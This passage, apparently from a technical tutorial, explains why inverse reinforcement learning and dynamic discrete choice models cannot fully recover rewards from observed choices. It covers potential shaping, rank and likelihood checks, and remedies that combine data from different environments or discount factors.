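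where E stands for the average over next states. The two terms in $h(s')$ have cancelled. What remains, $-h(s)$, is the same for every action in the state, so it comes straight out of the logarithm in the soft Bellman equation:

$$\sigma \ln \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - h(s)}{\sigma}\right) = V(s) - h(s).$$

Our trial value function therefore solves the equation for the new reward. Kang proves that the equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two candidates multiplies the gap between them by a factor of β or less. So $V(s) - h(s)$ is the new value function. All the long-run values in a state shift by the same amount, so their differences, and hence the policy, don't change.

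Are there other rewards that lead to the same policy? Suppose that *r* and *r′* both do, with value functions *V* and *V′*. Another way to write the logit formula is $\sigma \ln \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The left side is the same for both rewards, so the right sides must be equal:

$$r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathrm{E}[V(s')] - V(s) = r'(s,a) + \beta\,\mathrm{E}[V'(s')] - V'(s).$$

Rearranging this gives $r' = r + \beta\,\mathrm{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$ with $h = V - V'$, so every equivalent reward is a shaped version of the original. If the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise scale, the identified set has exactly one free number per state. One of these numbers only adds a constant to all the rewards, which happens when *h* is the same in every state.

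### The same behaviour from different rewards

In the two-room example, let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. The new reward for staying in A is still 0. Moving to B now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying in B earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving B earns 1 + 0 − 10 = −9.

Under these rewards, V(A) is still 12.41 but V(B) has fallen from 13.41 to 3.41. From A, moving is worth 9 + 0.9 × 3.41 = 12.07 and staying is worth 0.9 × 12.41 = 11.17, a difference of 0.9 as before. From B, staying is worth 3.07 and leaving is worth 2.17, so the difference is again 0.9.

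The table below gives these figures, along with a third set of rewards that comes from the choice probabilities themselves.

| | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run value | 11.17 | 12.07 | 13.07 | 12.17 |
| Reward with h(B) = 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Long-run value | 11.17 | 12.07 | 3.07 | 2.17 |
| Log-probability reward | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
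| Long-run value | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Probability (all three) | 0.289 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.289 |

The new rewards change only when the agent receives them. Originally, an agent that moved to B and stayed there for good received 1 in every later period, which was worth 9 at the moment of moving. Now it receives the 9 at once and nothing afterwards. If it leaves after one period, it receives −9 at that point, for a net gain of 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the original rewards. Along any path, the added terms sum to minus the value of *h* in the starting state, so they do not change the ranking of paths from that state.

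The two sets of rewards describe very different preferences, though. The first agent enjoys being in B, while the second gets nothing from being in either room but likes arriving in B and hates leaving it. With h(B) = 20, staying in B would earn −1 and staying in A would earn 0, so B would look like the worse room to stay in. All of these agents still move from A 71 percent of the time.

The choices still identify comparisons between plans that start in the same state. For instance, under every reward in the set, moving to B and staying there for a period is worth 1.71 more than staying in A for two periods, if the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. The choices do not identify comparisons between starting states. Starting in B is better than starting in A by 1 under the original rewards but worse by 9 under the new ones, so someone deciding which room to give the agent could not tell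 which is better by watching it.

### How economists and computer scientists found the result

Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are generally not identifiable. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) used a two-period model to work out how much the analyst must assume to identify the utilities. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. Fixing those quantities at different values gives a different set of utilities that fits just as well.

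Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any value function, exactly one reward produces both. The policy alone therefore gives no direct information about the value function.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had reached the same formula in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying how to help machines learn faster by adding rewards for progress. Such rewards can badly distort what a machine learns. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. If every step loses 1 point and every step towards the goal earns an extra 3, then a step forward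 and a step back earn 1 point in total, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping avoids this, because the agent loses by retreating whatever it gained by approaching the goal. A designer can use it to speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. But it also makes the reward harder for an analyst to recover, because rewards that differ only by this shaping have the same optimal policies.

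*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling by a positive number, no other change is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment. This result covers rewards that must work whatever the transition probabilities are. Cao and colleagues note that for an agent that never errs in one known environment, many other rewards lead to the same policy. Noise in the agent's choices reduces the set to shaped rewards alone. The cancellation also depends on the transition probabilities, so rewards that are equivalent in these rooms could predict different behaviour if someone locked the door between them.

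### Using the choice probabilities as a reward

One member of the identified set requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. If we choose *h* equal to the value function *V*, the shaped reward becomes

$$r_V(s,a) = \sigma \ln \pi(a|s),$$

and the new value function is zero in every state. In the two rooms, this gives −0.34 for the likelier action and −1.24 for the other. An agent with these rewards has no reason to think ahead, since every state is worth the same to it. It moves from A simply because it likes moving from A.

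Because the future is worth nothing under this reward, the discount factor makes no difference. An analyst could fit the agent's behaviour perfectly by assuming either that it was completely short-sighted or that it was very patient. Magnac and Thesmar credit this point to Manski, who proved in 1993 that any dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent.

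*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that if the candidate rewards are just the logarithms of candidate policies, a standard form of IRL becomes the same problem as fitting the choice probabilities directly. A reward recovered this way contains no more information than a table of the agent's choice probabilities. For IRL to provide more, the analyst has to restrict the rewards using assumptions that don't come from the choices themselves.

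### Why a perfect agent reveals less

It might seem that noise could only get in the way, and that an agent which always took the best action would be the ideal subject. In fact, its choices are less informative. Suppose the agent in the two rooms always moves from A and always stays in B. Its rewards then have to satisfy only two inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned} r(A,\text{stay}) &\le 0.1\,r(A,\text{move}) + 0.9\,r(B,\text{stay}) \\ r(B,\text{move}) &\le 1.9\,r(B,\text{stay}) - 0.9\,r(A,\text{move}) \end{aligned}$$

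Each line compares the observed policy with a single departure from it. For the noisy agent that takes the better action 71.1 percent of the time, the right side of each line must exceed the left by exactly 0.9. This gives two equations in four unknown rewards, which restrict the possible rewards to a plane, whereas two inequalities leave a four-dimensional region.

If the analyst already knows that the reward depends only on the room, the perfect agent's choices show only that B is at least as good as A. It would behave the same way if the reward in B were 0.001 or 1,000. The noisy agent's choices show that B is better by exactly one unit of noise. If the reward in B were 2 instead of 1, the noisy agent would move from A about 86 percent of the time.

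The perfect agent's choices also fit Ng and Russell's degenerate solution, a reward of zero everywhere, under which any policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post on their paper, explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes zero but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. A noisy agent's choices rule out zero immediately, because an agent with no preferences would move half the time.

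Another easy way to explain a perfect agent's behavior is to give it a fixed positive reward for doing what it was seen to do, and zero otherwise. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reward may be any positive number in each state, but the amounts can't differ too much. If moving from A earned 5 and staying in B earned only 0.01, the agent would do better to go back and forth between the rooms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies the same, and shows that other kinds of data leave different ambiguities.

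More noise helps only up to a point. With a noise scale of 1, an analyst needs about 600 visits to room A to estimate the advantage of moving with a standard error of 10 percent. With a noise scale of 100, the agent moves 50.2 percent of the time, and the same precision takes about 5 million visits. With a noise scale of 0.1, the agent stays in A only about once in 8,100 visits, so the analyst could watch for a long time without seeing it stay, and would know only that the advantage was large.

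As with the traveller's fares, the extra information depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Without that assumption, an analyst may be able to defend only the inequalities, and even those require assuming that the action chosen more often is the better one.

### Actions the agent never takes

For a perfect agent, the reward for an action it never takes has an upper limit but no lower one. Staying in A could earn −5 or −5 million, since either is bad enough to make the agent move. This can't happen in the logit model with finitely many actions, because the agent takes every available action some of the time. Only the rewards in states it never reaches are completely unrestricted by its choices.

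Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones such as a car's position and steering angle, for problems with a fixed number of periods. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of observed paths exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to the rewards for state-action combinations that occur with probability zero. When actions are continuous, any exact steering angle has probability zero, so the reward for that one angle could be anything without affecting the agent's expected reward.

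States the agent never reaches can matter more. If rewards may vary from period to period and the agent in the two rooms always starts in A, its first-period rewards in B could be anything. The analyst then has no basis for predicting its first move if it ever starts in B.

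## Testing whether the parameters are identifiable

With two rooms or two goals, we can find the equivalent settings by hand. For larger models, we need checks that a computer can run. The easiest checks use only the model, so an analyst can run them before collecting any data. The rest require fitting the model to simulated or real choices.

### Counting the unknowns

The two rooms have four unknown rewards but only two independent choice probabilities, one in each room, so the probabilities cannot determine the rewards even if the analyst knows the discount factor and the noise scale. The traveller's case has the same problem at a single price, where one probability would have to determine both her value of time and her noise scale. Two prices give two probabilities, which matches the number of unknowns.

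In a smooth model, having too few free probabilities proves that some parameters are not identifiable, but having enough doesn't prove that they all are. For example, suppose the reward depends only on the room, which leaves two unknowns and two free probabilities. The probability of moving from A and the probability of staying in B depend in the same way on the difference between the two rewards, so they are always equal. The second probability therefore adds no information, and the level of the rewards remains unknown.

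### Directions that leave the predictions unchanged

The Jacobian reveals this kind of duplication. It is a table showing how much each prediction changes when each parameter rises slightly. For the two rooms, at the original rewards, it looks like this:

| Change in log odds per unit of reward | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from A | −1.26 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
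| Staying in B | −0.26 | −0.64 | 1.64 | −0.74 |

Raising the reward for moving to B by 1 makes moving more attractive by 1. But the agent can collect that reward only in A, so being in A next period also becomes more valuable. This offsets 0.64 of the increase, leaving a net increase of 0.36.

The rank of the table is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows, which here is 2. With four unknowns, that leaves two independent directions in which the rewards can change without affecting behaviour. One adds the same amount to every reward. The other is the potential shaping with h(B) = 10 from earlier, which adds 9 for moving to B, subtracts 1 for staying there and subtracts 10 for leaving. Weighted by the entries in the first row, these last three changes add up to 0.36 × 9 − 0.64 − 0.26 × 10 = 0. If the reward depends only on the room, the two columns for each room merge, both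 rows become −0.9 and 0.9, and the rank falls to 1.

Instead, statisticians often use the information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves on average. It gives more weight to states the agent visits often and none to states it never visits, so it also shows gaps in the data. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the choices cannot show where the parameters lie along that direction. With data from several environments, the analyst adds a block of rows for each environment.

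Rounding error makes it hard to distinguish a zero determinant from a nearly zero one numerically. If the traveller faces prices of 10 and 20 euros, her Jacobian has a determinant of 0.04. If the prices are 10.00 and 10.10 euros, the determinant is 0.0004. The rank is 2 in both cases, but in the second the analyst would need a very large sample to estimate both parameters with useful precision.

The rank also describes only settings close to the one where it is computed. Suppose the travellers form two groups of equal size, with unknown values of time $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a known noise scale of 5. At values of 20 and 40 and prices of 10 and 20, the Jacobian has full rank, yet swapping the two values gives identical predictions. This swap only changes the labels, but a rank check would also miss a distant setting that fits equally well and has a different meaning. The check can also wrongly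 suggest that the values are not identifiable. If both groups value an hour at 30 euros, the Jacobian's two columns are identical and its rank is 1, although no other pair of values predicts the same choices.

Neither error occurs in one important class of models, where agents have an entropy bonus and their reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in these models the directions with zero curvature are the same at every setting, and that two settings predict the same behaviour if and only if they differ by such a direction. In the two rooms, for example, the two free directions stay the same even though the entries of the table depend on the rewards. So a check at any one setting gives the answer for all settings.

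### Problems with a known final period

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, turn the check into exact linear algebra for problems with a fixed number of periods and a reward that stays the same throughout. For every period *t*, state and action, the logit model implies

$$r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s) = \sigma \ln \pi_t(a|s),$$

where *V* is zero after the final period. The right side comes from the observed policy. The left side is linear in the unknown rewards and values, so the analyst can stack the equations for all reachable states into a matrix and compute which changes leave every left side the same. If the only such change to the rewards is adding a constant, the problem is what they call strongly identifiable. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. By their account, checking the earlier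 condition of Cao and colleagues takes time that grows exponentially with the number of periods.

An agent's choices in a final period can reveal a lot about its rewards. Suppose the agent lives in the two rooms for just two periods and can start in either room. Under the original rewards, both actions are equally good in the last period, so it moves from A half the time. Under the shaped rewards, moving from A earns 9 and staying earns nothing, so it moves 99.99 percent of the time. The matrix has eight equations and eight unknowns, and its rank is 7, so only the constant remains undetermined. But this result requires the reward to be the same in both periods. If it could change, an analyst could explain either pattern of choices by assigning a different reward to the last period.

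Shehab and colleagues tried the test on a five-by-five grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right for 15 periods, and a tenth of the time it goes to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The problem was strongly identifiable from any starting cell, but not after they removed the possibility of staying put. This is probably because, if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that always moves to a neighbouring cell alternates between dark and light squares, so extra reward on the dark squares arrives in the same periods whatever the agent does.

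The same thing can happen without a final period. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable up to a constant if and only if only constant functions Φ make $\Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{E}[\Phi(s')]$ independent of the action. On the chessboard, a function equal to 1 on dark squares and 0 on light ones also makes this expression independent of the action, so the condition fails.

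Walls can also make it impossible to recover some rewards from the policy. In one version of the grid, the agent started in a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In another, a wall forced it up the left-hand column. In both, some changes to the rewards in those cells had no effect on the policy. Shehab and colleagues then assumed, for the walled grid, that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. Under this assumption, the test only has to consider undetectable changes that are also weighted sums of the two distances. For three of the four landmark placements they show, no such changes existed, so the analyst could recover the reward exactly. For the fourth, the analyst could recover it only up to an added constant. This would happen, for example, with landmarks in opposite corners, since the two distances then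 add up to 8 in every cell.

There are also weaker conditions under which the policy determines the total reward of each path up to a constant. These take longer to check because the number of possible paths usually grows exponentially with the number of periods. All the tests assume that the analyst knows the exact policy, so a problem can pass them and still require an impractical amount of data.

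### Simulating choices and refitting

To find out how much data a problem requires, an analyst can choose some parameters, simulate choices from them, and check whether the fitting procedure recovers the parameters. It helps to fit the exact choice probabilities before simulated choices, because if the procedure fails even then, more data of the same kind won't help.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, ran such an experiment on a grid where the rewards changed five times in 50 periods. Their method looks for the reward with the fewest changes that is consistent with the policy. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes for each of ten random rewards. When the policy was estimated from simulated paths, it found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 paths, 3.5 with a million, and all five with 8 million. The failures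 were therefore due to sampling error. They were all undercounts, because a reward with fewer changes fits more easily when the method allows for error in the estimated policy.

The analyst should compare the parameters as well as the predictions, because wrong parameters can predict almost as well as the true ones. Dong and Zeng simulated 50,000 noisy decisions from the first pair of quadratic goals discussed earlier, with both goals halved. They treated the squared terms as known and estimated the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true coefficients were (3, 1) for the first goal and (−6, −5) for the second. In one run, the estimates were (1.83, 0.00) and (−5.64, −4.72). The average prediction error was 0.024, hardly more than the 0.0227 for the true parameters, and the estimated efficient set almost coincided with the true one. We can check that (9/7, 0) and (−48/7, −7) produce exactly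 the same efficient set as the true coefficients.

Simulation also reveals errors caused by numerical shortcuts. When Dong and Zeng estimated the limits in the constraints from 150 decisions, the average error was 0.51 with 6 trial weights and 0.11 with 41. More decisions would have done little to reduce the error caused by using so few trial weights.

A successful simulation can be misleading if the procedure already favours the right answer. In the triangle with the corner at O, an analyst who simulates with costs of (3, 1) and also uses (3, 1) as the prior guess will recover them perfectly, even though every cost vector in the wedge fits. Drawing the true parameters at random and starting the search from a different point guards against this, but the analyst can still miss a problem that arises only at untested settings.

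### Flat ridges after fitting

Once real choices are available, the analyst can use a likelihood profile to see how well other parameter values fit them. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records the best log-likelihood. If the traveller faces only the price of 10 euros, every noise scale has a matching value of time that fits equally well, so the profile is flat.

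Now suppose she faces each of the two prices on 100 mornings and pays 73 times at 10 euros and 27 times at 20. The profile log-likelihood peaks at a noise scale of about 5. At a noise scale of 10, it is 5.2 lower. The usual 95 percent interval includes every noise scale at which the log-likelihood is less than 1.92 below its peak, here from about 3.8 to 7.3.

With prices of 10.00 and 10.10, the profile looks flat even with 10,000 mornings at each price. Doubling the noise scale from 5 to 10 lowers the expected log-likelihood by only 0.05. The analyst therefore can't use a profile from finite data to tell equivalent settings from nearly equivalent ones, and has to use the rank instead.

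Profiles are better than standard errors at showing how far a ridge extends, since standard errors usually reflect only the curvature at the best fit. Both can miss a separate peak some distance away, but restarting the fit from many different points can help find one. If the fits end at different parameters with the same likelihood, the data can't distinguish between those parameters. Fits that all end at the same parameters are reassuring but not conclusive.

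Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound on the squared parameter error that is inversely proportional to the number of observed paths. The bound weights the error in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so the actual error in a nearly flat direction can be large even when the weighted error is small.

In a Bayesian analysis, the ridge appears in the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the choices and the prior, but the prior can hide it. Suppose the only price is 10 euros and the analyst's prior limits the value of time to between 20 and 40 euros. The posterior then rules out noise scales above about 10, because they would need a higher value of time, and this limit may seem to come from the choices. Plotting the two parameters together shows the ridge, and repeating the analysis with a wider prior moves the limit.

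### Searching for the most distant equivalent

Dong and Zeng look for a distant rival directly. Their test is for problems with several goals and unknown weights, and it has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the observed decisions, using a grid of trial weights.
2. Draw a new set of weights and compute the best decision for each under the fitted parameters. These decisions are a sample of the fitted efficient set.
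3. Among all allowed parameters, find the setting furthest from the fit under which each of these decisions is still best for at least one of a third set of weights. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters.
4. If the distance is greater than zero, conclude that the problem is not identifiable.

The computer solves the third step as an optimization problem, with yes-or-no variables that match each decision to a weight.

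If the second step produces too few decisions, a rival may explain all of them but not the rest of the efficient set, which gives a false alarm. If the third step uses too few weights, it can make the opposite error and exclude a rival that is equivalent. In the quadratic example, a person with a weight of 0.1 on $f_1$ behaves like one with a weight of 0.12 on $g_1$. A grid in steps of 0.05 does not include 0.12, so a strict search would reject the second pair of goals.

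If the solver stops before finding the most distant setting, a positive distance is still evidence that the parameters aren't identifiable, but a distance of zero doesn't establish that they are. If the original fit was poor, the test is applied to the wrong setting.

### The three-goal experiment

Dong and Zeng applied the test to people who want as much as possible of three quantities, subject to

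$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 5, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3 \le 9,$$

with none of the quantities negative. Written as goals to minimize, the true coefficients are (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The efficient decisions form two flat faces, a quadrilateral where the first limit binds and a triangle where the second does.

They sampled decisions from both faces and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each quantity. In the fit, no coefficient could be positive, and each goal's coefficients had to sum to −1. They report two estimates. The first, which used 20 decisions and 50 trial weights, recovered both efficient faces but none of the true goals. The test started from the second.

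| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goals | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| First estimate | (−0.2280, −0.1594, −0.6126) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0) | (0, −0.3264, −0.6736) |
| Second estimate | (−0.3333, −0.3333, −0.3333) | (−0.3450, −0.3450, −0.3099) | (−0.1227, −0.1227, −0.7546) |
| Most distant setting found from the second estimate | (−0.0222, −0.0222, −0.9556) | (0, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
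| Estimate with two goals fixed | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (−0.0758, −0.0758, −0.8484) |

Each agent has its own goal, but the second estimate gives every agent a goal that weights the two quantities equally, which would make them all indifferent between gaining more of the first and more of the second.

With 200 efficient decisions and 200 weights, the search found a setting at a distance of 4.3089 from the second estimate. The largest possible distance between two settings is 6. Part of the 4.3089 comes from listing the goals in a different order, but the distance is still about 3.05 when we match each goal to its closest counterpart, so the problem is not identifiable.

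However, the search did not find the most distant equivalent. The true goals, listed in reverse order, are 4.398 away from the second estimate and give exactly the same efficient set. The search likely missed them because of the sampled weights. With the true goals, a decision inside the quadrilateral is best only when the weights are exactly 1/3 each, and a decision inside the triangle is best only when they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the sample lacks either combination, the search rejects the true goals.

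This also explains why more data could not help. A decision inside the quadrilateral is best only for someone who values the three quantities equally, and a decision inside the triangle is best only for someone who values the third quantity three times as much as each of the others. Any three goals explain every efficient decision if one weighting of them gives the first valuation and another weighting gives the second.

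Dong and Zeng next fixed the first two goals at their true values and estimated only the third. Their estimate was (−0.0758, −0.0758, −0.8484), while the true value was (0, 0, −1). Better data would not have corrected this error either, because with the first two goals fixed, a third goal of (−*a*, −*a*, −1 + 2*a*) gives the same efficient set for any *a* from 0 to 0.2.

Finally, they combined three remedies by using 200 decisions, holding the first two goals fixed, and assuming they knew the weights behind each decision. This time they recovered the true third goal.

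The paper doesn't report which goals the known weights alone would have identified, but we can work it out for the case without noise. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the coefficients of the three goals. Decisions inside the quadrilateral, with weights of 1/3 each, imply that $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = (-1, -1, -1)$. Decisions inside the triangle, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, imply that $c_1 + c_2 + 3c_3 = (-1, -1, -3)$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2c_3 = (0, 0, -2)$, so $c_3 = (0, 0, -1)$, the true third goal. The equations give only the sum of the other two, $c_1 + c_2 = (-1, -1, 0)$, so both could be $(-0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The known weights therefore identify the third goal, but separating the first two requires information about at least one of them.

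## Collecting more data, and when only new conditions help

The most natural remedy is to collect more data, but whether this works can depend on which numbers are unknown. Dong and Zeng tried it twice on the quadratic problem with goals $f_1$ and $f_2$, each time with different unknowns.

### Two experiments on one problem

In one experiment, the analyst knew the goals and had to estimate the limits in the constraints $3x_1 - x_2 \le 6$ and $x_2 \le 3$. With 41 trial weights, the average distance between the estimated limits and the true ones fell from 1.380 with 5 decisions to 0.484 with 20 and 0.111 with 150.

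This is ordinary sampling error only for the limit on $x_2$. Everyone with a weight below 2/9 on $f_1$ chooses $x_2 = 3$, so their decisions lie along that limit. The other limit touches the efficient set only at (3, 3). Raising it from 6 to 8 wouldn't change anybody's choice, so the decisions show only that it is at least 6. The search probably stopped near the right number because it started at a limit of zero and loosened it from there.

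In the other experiment, the analyst knows the limits and estimates the linear coefficients of the goals. This is the simulation from the previous section where 50,000 decisions gave (1.83, 0.00) for the first goal instead of (3, 1). With 21 trial weights, the average prediction error was 0.026 with 50 decisions and 0.024 with both 250 and 50,000. More decisions from the same region can't correct the estimate, because other coefficients give exactly the same efficient set.

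Data from a different feasible region could identify the coefficients. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be negative, the data include people with every weight from 0 to 1, and the squared terms are known, then only the true coefficients explain all the decisions. Any rival pair that traces the same curve extends past the true pair's range at one end and stops short of it at the other. The original constraints can hide the shortfall, because everyone with a weight above 5/6 ends up at (0, 0).

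Similarly, in the triangle with its corner at O, a decision maker who chooses O may have any cost ratio $c_1/c_2$ from 1/6 to 6. If the limit $6x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ becomes $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, she will stay at O when her ratio is below 2 and move to the new corner at (−1, 2) when it is above 2. Either choice narrows the range, which repeated choices in the old triangle would never do.

### Locking the door

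For the agent in the two rooms, we found two very different rewards that predict the same behaviour. The original reward is 1 for being in B. The shaped reward, with h(B) = 10, is 9 for moving to B, 0 for staying in either room, and −9 for leaving B.

Now suppose someone locks the door from A's side. The agent can still try to move from A, but it stays where it is. Moving from B still works. Both actions in A now lead to the same place, so future rewards cancel, and the log odds of trying the door are $r(A,\text{move}) - r(A,\text{stay})$ at a noise scale of 1. This difference is 0 under the original reward, so the agent tries the door half the time, and 9 under the shaped reward, so it tries the door 99.99 percent of the time.

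| | Door open | Door locked from A | Door open, discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward: tries to leave A | 71.1% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Original reward: stays in B | 71.1% | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Shaped reward: tries to leave A | 71.1% | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| Shaped reward: stays in B | 71.1% | 0.07% | 98.9% |

The predictions for B differ just as much. An agent with the original reward becomes reluctant to leave B, since it couldn't get back in. An agent with the shaped reward leaves almost every time, because it can then collect 9 for each push at a locked door.

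To see that the locked door removes all the ambiguity except a constant, take any reward that fits the open-door behaviour. It must be a shaped version of the original, so with the door locked its log odds of trying to leave A are

$$r_h(A,\text{move}) - r_h(A,\text{stay}) = 0 + 0.9\,\bigl(h(B) - h(A)\bigr).$$

The observed log odds are 0, so h(A) = h(B). If both equal *c*, shaping adds the same constant, 0.9*c* − *c* = −0.1*c*, to every reward.

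An analyst can do this without knowing the original reward. The log-probability reward from earlier is −1.24 for staying in A and −0.34 for moving. It fits the open-door behaviour, but these two values differ by 0.9, and the locked door requires them to be equal. Shaping the reward with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = −1 removes the difference. The result is −1.24 for either action in A and −0.24 for either action in B, which is the original reward minus 1.24.

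This argument holds only if the agent earns the reward for attempting the door, whether or not it opens. If the agent earned the 9 only on arriving in B, an attempt at the locked door would earn nothing, and the shaped reward would again predict 50 percent. When rewards may depend on where an action leads, the potential-shaping terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are, so choices at a locked door cannot distinguish the two rewards. Analysts who combine environments have to assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

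### Two environments or two discount factors

Cao and colleagues give the general condition for a pair of environments with the same states and actions. Let β and E stand for the discount factor and the average over next states in one environment, and $\tilde\beta$ and $\tilde{\mathrm{E}}$ for those in the other. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

$$w(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\beta\,\tilde{\mathrm{E}}[\tilde w(s')] \quad\text{for every state and action}$$

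holds only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. Apart from the sign, each side is a potential shaping in its own environment, so the condition requires that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is invisible in both. If it holds, then either exactly one reward fits both policies, up to a constant, or none does. The agents must be noisy, with the same reward and a known noise scale.

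Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a rank check. The matrix has a row for each state and action and a column for each state in each environment. An entry is 1 if the column's state is the current one and 0 otherwise, minus the discounted probability of going to that state. For the two rooms, with the open door in the first two columns and the locked door in the last two, it is

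$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With *n* states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1. Here the rank is 3, as required. The check extends to three or more environments. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. A ten-by-ten grid also passed when the two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray, 20 percent of the time in one and 40 percent in the other.

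The environment doesn't have to change if the analyst can observe two agents who have the same reward but different levels of patience. The last column of the table gives the predictions for a less patient agent in the open rooms. This agent tries to leave A 62 percent of the time under the original reward and 99 percent under the shaped one. In general, comparing two such agents works under the same condition that lets a single agent's choices identify a reward that depends only on the state, so it fails on the chessboard from the previous section. The analyst also has to know both discount factors.

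When the state is a number that the agent's action shifts, and the reward is quadratic, Cao and colleagues prove that observing a second agent with a different discount factor is always enough. For the squared and cross terms, the coefficients that fit one agent's behaviour form a line in three-dimensional space. A second agent gives another line, and the true coefficients lie where the two cross. If the lines are parallel, they coincide, and the second agent adds no information about these terms.

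### Changes that leave the ambiguity in place

Some changes don't affect choices, so they provide no new information. If the railway raises both of the traveller's fares by 5 euros, the price of the half hour stays the same. Similarly, moving a side of the triangle without tilting it doesn't change the cone of costs at the corner.

Other changes affect the situation but cancel each other out. Suppose a second agent in the two rooms is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, but in each period has a 5.3 percent chance of landing in a random room whatever it does. Its actions matter for the next period only 94.7 percent of the time, so its effective discount factor is 0.947 × 0.95, or about 0.9, the same as the first agent's. The two agents therefore behave identically under every possible reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement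 Learning* (2022) describes all such failures as cases where one potential shapes the reward in the first environment, another shapes it in the second, and the two shaped rewards are identical.

More interaction within one environment doesn't help either. Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains even in cooperative IRL, where a person and a machine act together and the person can actively clear up the machine's uncertainty.

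Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather, the analyst can't recover part of the reward, however many agents are observed. A commuter who enjoys sunny mornings enjoys them whichever train she takes, so her choice of train can't reveal how much she enjoys them. As long as she can't influence the weather, this doesn't affect predictions of her choices, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how well off she is.

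### Predicting without the full reward

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to recover the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two observed environments gives the right policy in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third would rule out none of those rewards. The analyst can check this with another rank comparison before anyone has acted in the third environment.

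They tried it on a grid where the wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. The agent can't affect the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, they could train an agent that acted optimally under a new one, and further patterns added nothing. They conjecture that the number of patterns needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

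They also used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The two observed environments had productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, far short of the 799 needed for full identification, but the two environments were still enough to predict the firm's policy when the standard deviation was 0.6. This seems the more useful result for policy work, where the question is usually about one proposed change.

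### Choosing the experiments

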